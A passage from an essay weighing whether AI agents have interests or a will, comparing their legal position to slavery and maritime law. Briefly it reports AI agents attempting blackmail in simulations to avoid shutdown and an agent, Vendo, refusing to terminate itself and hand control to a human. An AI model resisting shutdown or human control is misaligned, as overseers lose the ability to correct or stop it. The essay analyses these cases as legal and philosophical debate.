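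If AI systems have no interests, the ban could be justified only by its effects on people, like a rule against sinking one's own ship. If they do have interests, ordinary business decisions might harm them, including the decision to start seventeen copies for a small job and end them when it is done. Legislators would then face the choice Ruffin faced in Lydia's case, between protecting a being and upholding its owner's power. This contradiction returns only if AI systems have interests, and one company's policy is not evidence that they do.

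### What if an AI agent has no will of its own?

Ruffin's claim that a slave had "no will of his own" was false, but the same claim may be true of Luna, and that is the best reason to think the history of slavery is a misleading guide to AI agents. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay quote, compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for people.

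Much of what happened in the experiments fits this description. Anthropic reduced Claudius's unwise discounts by rewriting its instructions, a kind of control no master had over a slave. In Project Deal, one agent bargained in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its owner had asked it to. Bansal and colleagues attribute their customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to a conflict between the agents' goals and the customers'. On this view, an AI agent that gives away the stock is a faulty machine that its maker should repair, and it makes no sense to ask whether it was disloyal or what would deter it.

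Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents choose many of their own steps and sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them. In simulations, some have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This shows that software can work against its owner's wishes, but not that it cares whether it succeeds. Vendo refused when a Fortune staff member asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, but a program instructed to keep a shop running might do the same without caring whether it survived.

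If AI agents have no will, giving them duties without rights, or deleting them, does not wrong them. The other four contradictions do not depend on a will. The steamship *China* had none, and judges still had to decide who should pay when a pilot its owners had not chosen sank another vessel. Even the Roman rules on slaves' contracts remain useful, because the master's liability mostly depended on what he had authorised, known about or gained.
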